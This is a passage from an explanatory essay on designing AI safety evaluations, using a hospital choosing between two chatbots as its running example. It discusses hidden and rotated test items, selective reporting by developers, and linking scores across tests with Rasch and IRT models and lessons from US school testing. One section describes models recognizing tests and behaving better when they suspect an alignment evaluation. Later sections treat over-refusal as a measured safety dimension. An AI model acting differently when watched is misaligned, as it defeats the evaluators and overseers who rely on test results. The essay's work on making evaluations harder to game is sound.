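Hiding test items is probably the easiest protection against gaming, and both AILuminate and NIST's AITE programme do it. The items can still leak if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer receives the questions and secrecy depends on its promise not to keep them. Readers also have to trust the evaluator. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators hiding some or all of their method, using Scale AI's privately curated leaderboard as an example. Scale AI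 has also sold training data to AI developers, so it may be ranking its own customers.

Rotating questions limits the damage from a leak to one round of testing. As Chatbot Arena showed, it does little against a developer that has plenty of earlier questions to practise on. Choosing contexts at random works better against such a developer. If a developer tunes its model for 5 of 50 possible settings and the evaluator later draws four at random, there is a 65% chance that the model was tuned for none of the four. Tuning for all 50 would take much more work and would come close to making the model safer in general. The evaluator has to publish the full list and the method of drawing beforehand, or developers may suspect that someone chose the contexts deliberately.

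To prevent selective reporting, Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many private versions each developer can test, such as three at a time. Registering tailored tests in advance would also help, because a hospital could see how many tests a supplier had started and what pass marks it had set. Neither rule reduces comparability. Outside evaluators help only if they are independent enough to use these powers and, as OpenAI notes, they have less access than developers to realistic conversations. They may therefore report results more honestly but use tests that a model can more easily recognize.

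None of the four remedies does much to stop a model from recognizing a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends giving a model matched prompts, one worded like a test and the other like ordinary use, and reporting the difference. It found that the effect's size depended on the type of cue and the judge model, so one pair of wordings is not enough. A small difference is encouraging, though it could also mean that the model recognized both versions as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the setting is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects an alignment test deserves less weight, and evaluators have to check it against what the model does after release.

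The hospital can make its test harder to game than a public leaderboard. After both suppliers have delivered their final versions, it could draw a random sample of the previous week's messages to its nurses, remove the names and give the same messages to A and B. The suppliers would not have seen the questions or chosen the scenarios, and little in the messages would distinguish the test from ordinary use. The hospital could then compare A fairly with B, but not with a chatbot that another hospital had tested on its own messages.

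## Whether results from different tests can be put on one scale

If two hospitals test chatbots on their own patients' messages, nobody can compare the failure rates directly. A conversion formula, like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, would let each hospital keep a test that suited its patients and still let buyers compare the results. That would remove much of the tradeoff between standardized and context-specific tests. Testing specialists call this kind of conversion "linking". Schools have tried it for decades, often with disappointing results, and researchers are now trying it with AI benchmarks.

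### Four kinds of link

In the early 1990s, the testing specialists Robert Mislevy and Robert Linn sorted methods for linking test scores by how strong a comparison each supports. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) draws on their work to define four methods.

| Method | What it requires | Example with chatbots | What the link allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Tests with the same specification, conditions and purpose, and about the same difficulty and reliability | Two draws of 2,000 questions from one pool | Either score can replace the other |
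| Calibration | Tests of the same thing, which may differ in length or difficulty | A long test and a short version of it | One scale, but with larger errors for the short test |
| Projection | One group that has taken both tests, which may measure different things | Predicting results on a hospital's test from a public benchmark | Predictions in one direction, for similar chatbots |
| Moderation | Matching score distributions, or judges who agree on what each grade means | Two hospitals agree on what counts as "good" and grade their own results | Very general comparisons |

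Projection, which predicts a score on one test from a score on another, works even for quite different tests, but it isn't a true conversion. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.8. A chatbot that scores 2 standard deviations above average on the first will probably score about 1.6 above average on the second, because part of its high score came from luck or from strengths that the second test doesn't measure. Projecting 1.6 back onto the first test gives 1.28, whereas a true conversion would return the original 2.

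Equating is much stricter. It should make no difference to test takers which version they get, so the two versions need equal reliability. The earlier chatbot with a 3% failure rate had a 20% chance of meeting a 2% limit in a test of 300 replies. In a test of 100 replies its chance is 42%, so its supplier would prefer the shorter test even if the questions were equally hard.

The most direct way to link two tests is to give both to the same group, but pupils get tired and may learn something from the first test that helps with the second. AI evaluators have a large advantage over schools here because they can give each test to a fresh copy of the same model, which avoids both problems.

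### Linking through shared questions

Another way to link two tests is to include some of the same questions in both. Evaluators then need a formula that separates the strength of the test taker from the difficulty of the questions. The simplest comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

In a safety test, a pass is a safe reply, and "ability" is the chatbot's general tendency to give one. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a pass is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88% when it is two units above. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point on each test's scale is arbitrary.

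Suppose two hospitals use different tests, A and B, and each sets zero at the average difficulty of the questions unique to its test. The shared questions have a mean difficulty of 0.2 on A's scale and 0.9 on B's. To convert from B's scale to A's, the hospitals subtract the difference of 0.7, so a chatbot with an ability of 1.5 on B has an ability of 0.8 on A. On either scale, its ability is 0.6 above the mean difficulty of the shared questions, which gives it a 65% chance of passing a typical one. Its chance is 82% on a typical question unique to B but 69% on one unique to A. The hospitals could easily mistake this difference in question difficulty for a difference between chatbots.

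The calculation assumes that the shared questions are equally hard at both hospitals. Suppose they are mostly about emergencies, and the second hospital's long instructions make emergencies harder for any chatbot to spot. The shared questions become 0.5 harder there, while the rest of test B is unaffected. Without this effect, their difficulty on B's scale would have been 0.4. The correct adjustment is therefore 0.2, and the second hospital's chatbot has an ability of 1.3 on A's scale, not 0.8. If the first hospital's chatbot has an ability of 1.0, the faulty link wrongly ranks it above the second hospital's.

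Evaluators can spot and leave out a few shared questions that become harder, but if all of them become harder together, the results look the same as if test B's other questions were easier. The hospitals could tell which has happened by running the same models on the shared questions in both settings. But a single correction would work only if the second setting made the questions harder by the same amount for every model (no model-by-context interaction). The questions also have to stay secret, and each additional hospital that uses them is another place where they could leak.

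Rasch's formula also assumes that every question separates safer models from less safe ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 models, and rejected it for all eight. They gave each question its own discrimination, a number that multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. If a model's ability is one unit above a question's difficulty, its chance of passing is 57% when the discrimination is 0.3 and 95% when it is 3.

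These extra numbers are hard to estimate for AI benchmarks, which have far fewer test takers than the thousands who take a school test. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench questions that discriminated best between models in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Statistical constraints on extreme values raised the figure to 68%. A hospital that has tested only two chatbots can't estimate its questions' difficulty with any precision, so it would have to run many more models on its test before linking it to another test.

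### American schools and the search for a common scale

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested linking the tests that schools already used, and Congress asked the National Research Council (NRC) whether this was feasible. The NRC's 1999 study *Uncommon Measures* concluded that the existing tests could not feasibly all be put on a single scale. It also concluded that schools could not report each pupil's result on the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with low stakes for pupils. It found that linking fewer tests was not much more promising unless they were very similar.

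Links between tests worked better for averages than for individuals. The National Research Council describes a study of 2,824 pupils in North Carolina that predicted the state's NAEP results with modest error. However, the link had to be adjusted by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. In another study of four states, the 95% interval for one pupil's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide, so a pupil with an average linked score could be anywhere from about the 16th to the 84th percentile.

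Intervals this wide are normal even when tests are closely related. Virginia found a correlation of 0.81 between two mathematics tests, which means that a prediction of one pupil's score from the other test has a 95% interval about 2.3 standard deviations wide. Many of these errors cancel out in a state average. Choosing a chatbot is harder because the buyer has to compare individual chatbots, so the errors don't cancel out.

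In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study successfully linked eight popular reading tests on one scale. The work cost $1 million and used 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils for the linking alone. The results were obsolete by the time they came out, mainly because the tests had changed, and AI benchmarks change faster than school tests did.

Links can also become inaccurate when one of the tests starts to matter more. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, probably because teaching moved closer to what the state tests covered. A link from before the change would overstate how well pupils would do on NAEP. Similarly, if developers began to compete on a public safety benchmark, an earlier link between it and a hospital's private test would probably overstate how well their models would do on the private test.

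California considered letting school districts choose from a list of linked tests, with financial rewards for high-scoring schools. Many experts doubted that the tests could be linked satisfactorily, and many people feared that districts would pick whichever test best matched their curriculum. The state gave up the plan and chose one test for everyone.

The NRC's companion study, *Embedding Questions* (1999), concluded that placing some national questions inside each state's own test would not produce valid and comparable national scores for individual pupils while the tests differed substantially in content or conditions. A few questions can't represent a whole test, and pupils may answer them differently at another time of year or when the results have consequences. NAEP's 1986 reading results had already shown large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds after several changes to the test in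 1984. Researchers later found that a number of very small effects had combined to make a substantial difference in the results.

### Vermont's portfolios

Vermont applied the same scoring rules to different work. From 1988 it developed a system in which fourth- and eighth-grade pupils collected their writing and mathematics work in portfolios, and teachers marked the portfolios against common criteria. The state wanted to set a high common standard while preserving local variation in teaching. This is close to the third approach to AI evaluation, which uses common rules of evidence with different tests.

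In the first statewide year, markers often disagreed about the same piece of work. Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*, found average correlations between two markers of only 0.33 to 0.43 on individual criteria. The correlations were 0.75 and 0.67 on Vermont's uniform writing test, where every pupil answered the same prompt. The researchers thought the scoring system and the markers' training might both have contributed to the disagreement, and that portfolios might always be harder to mark consistently than a uniform test because their tasks vary.

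Vermont gave up most of its planned uses of the scores. In June 1993 it brought the markers to one site for five days, where they practised on sample work twice a day. *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year* (Koretz, Klein and colleagues, 1993) compared the results for total scores, which are more reliable than scores on individual criteria.

| Correlation between two markers' total scores | 1992 | 1993 |
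|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Mathematics marking had become fairly consistent, but the scores were still not comparable. Teachers had different rules about who chose the tasks, how much pupils could revise and how much help they could get, so a pupil might have had a better portfolio only because they got more help.

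The program did better as a way to improve teaching. *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994) reports that mathematics teachers put more emphasis on solving problems and explaining the answers. RAND's *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) concluded that the program had largely failed to provide good data on pupils' performance but had promising effects on instruction. A critical 1998 Los Angeles Times article, *‘Leading the Nation’--Where?*, quotes RAND as calling some later improvements in reliability "slight" and "trivial". A hospital might likewise learn a good deal from testing its own chatbot even if nobody else could use the score.

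On one mathematics criterion in 1992, two markers gave the same score 89% of the time, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.35. Nearly every pupil had received the lowest mark, so the markers would often have agreed by chance. Safety tests can have the same problem. If two clinicians each flagged 5% of a chatbot's replies as unsafe at random, they would still agree on about 90% of all the replies. Hospitals that want to show consistent marking should therefore report how often their clinicians agree specifically about the unsafe replies.

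### A single scale for AI ability

AI researchers have had more success in linking tests of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark had a score, but every model had results on at least four benchmarks. These overlaps do the work that shared questions do in the hospital example. The formula is:

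score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one number for capability, and each benchmark has one for difficulty and one for slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. The researchers gave WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 85% and 93%.

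The scale fits the data fairly well. It accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with results for more than 25 models, and 81% on those with more than 40. Most or all of these scores helped to set the formula, so the figures are little evidence of how well it would predict new ones. Ho and colleagues ran a tougher check using METR's results on how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it takes a human. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

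Ho and colleagues don't think ability is really a single number. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. The method also treats each benchmark as one unit, so splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its influence. Many of the scores came from outside sources that tested different models with different software.

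*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method closer to projection. It predicts a model's missing scores from the scores the model already has. With 2,604 scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks, its median error on scores held back for testing was 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to skip some tests, but not to choose between two chatbots that are three points apart.

### Rating questions by what they demand

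Rating questions on a common scale could link tests that have no questions or models in common. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 guides for rating how much a question demands abilities such as logical reasoning, recognizing what one doesn't know, and knowledge of natural science. The levels run from 0 to "5 or more". GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of the questions.

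The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time, and this doesn't depend on which other models took the test. The ratings help explain why scores on two tests of "reasoning" can be very different. One DeepSeek model answered 90.5% of questions correctly on a school mathematics benchmark but 13.3% on a set of hard olympiad problems. Its quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5, while typical questions required a level of about 2 on the school benchmark and at least 4 in the olympiad set.

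Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the ratings to predict individual answers. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve, the same measure as for Epic's sepsis model. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Tables in their 2025 preprint show that the decline on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which is discouraging because these are closest to the leading models of late 2026.

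A hospital could use this method to predict failures that come from lack of ability. It could rate its messages for how much medical knowledge they require and how hard it is to tell that something is missing, then estimate which ones a chatbot is likely to get wrong. It would have to check these estimates against its own clinicians' marks before relying on them.

The method is less suited to failures in which a model could behave safely but doesn't. A model that explains how to steal a patient's identity may be able to refuse, so more ability won't necessarily make it safer. Zhou and colleagues leave ratings for safety and for models' inclinations to future research.

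### Whether safety has a single dimension

A single number is a reasonable approximation of a model's ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks.

That factor may partly reflect model size. *AI Cartography* (2026) found that a general factor related to size dominated benchmark scores, and showed that two models could have the same total score on every benchmark but different underlying abilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) separated the effect of size from models' abilities. This method fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better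 than a method based on how performance grows with scale.

Safety scores don't fit a single scale nearly as well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete results on their eight benchmarks for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77% and fitted well:

- **Refusal strictness.** Three benchmarks of harmful requests measured this. An over-refusal benchmark measured it in reverse, with correlations of about −0.7 with two of the others.
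- **Truthfulness.** This was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- **Contextual harm.** Models that did well on this tended to be strict about refusing too, with a correlation of 0.65.

The factor names are only rough labels. The truthfulness factor, for example, includes a benchmark meant to test refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also say their data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three. The finding that a single factor fits poorly is easier to trust, because Desai and colleagues found the same tradeoff between refusal and over-refusal.

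Other research on safety benchmarks gives conflicting answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of AI agents and found a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22, so it did not infer a common safety factor. Its main comparison included only 18 models, so it could have missed a weak factor. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was not enough even within HarmBench, a single benchmark of harmful requests. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found strong evidence of a single dimension in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. It linked the languages' scales to compare how hard the requests were in each language.

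These results are compatible if models refuse many kinds of plainly harmful requests for the same reason, while truthfulness, over-refusal and agents' behaviour depend on other things. One scale may therefore work for measuring refusal of plainly harmful requests, although benchmarks that disagree about privacy or hate speech would still need separate scales.

Putting several dimensions on one scale would give suppliers a new way to game the results. Suppose one model scores 2 for refusing harmful requests and 0 for truthfulness, and another scores 0 and 2. The first takes a test that is 80% about refusal, the second takes one that is 80% about truthfulness, and both get 1.6. If the tests are equally hard for the average model, linking them would make the two models appear equally safe. But if both models took the refusal test, the first would score 1.6 and the second 0.4, and the truthfulness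 test would reverse the order. Each supplier would therefore gain by choosing the test that favors its model, as people in California feared school districts would do.

Reporting each dimension separately would avoid this, and it need not take many questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25 questions for each of their three factors. For models they hadn't used to choose the questions, these short tests gave nearly the same rankings as the full set, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. However, the short tests reproduce the benchmarks' results and don't show how a model will behave in use.

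A group of hospitals could try linking their tests on an equally narrow measure, such as missed emergencies. Each would add the same secret emergency messages to its own test and run the same thirty or so models with its own instructions and records. The results would show whether one correction for each hospital was enough to put the chatbots on a common scale. Even a successful link would leave out the nurses, because the hospitals can't all use the same nurses.
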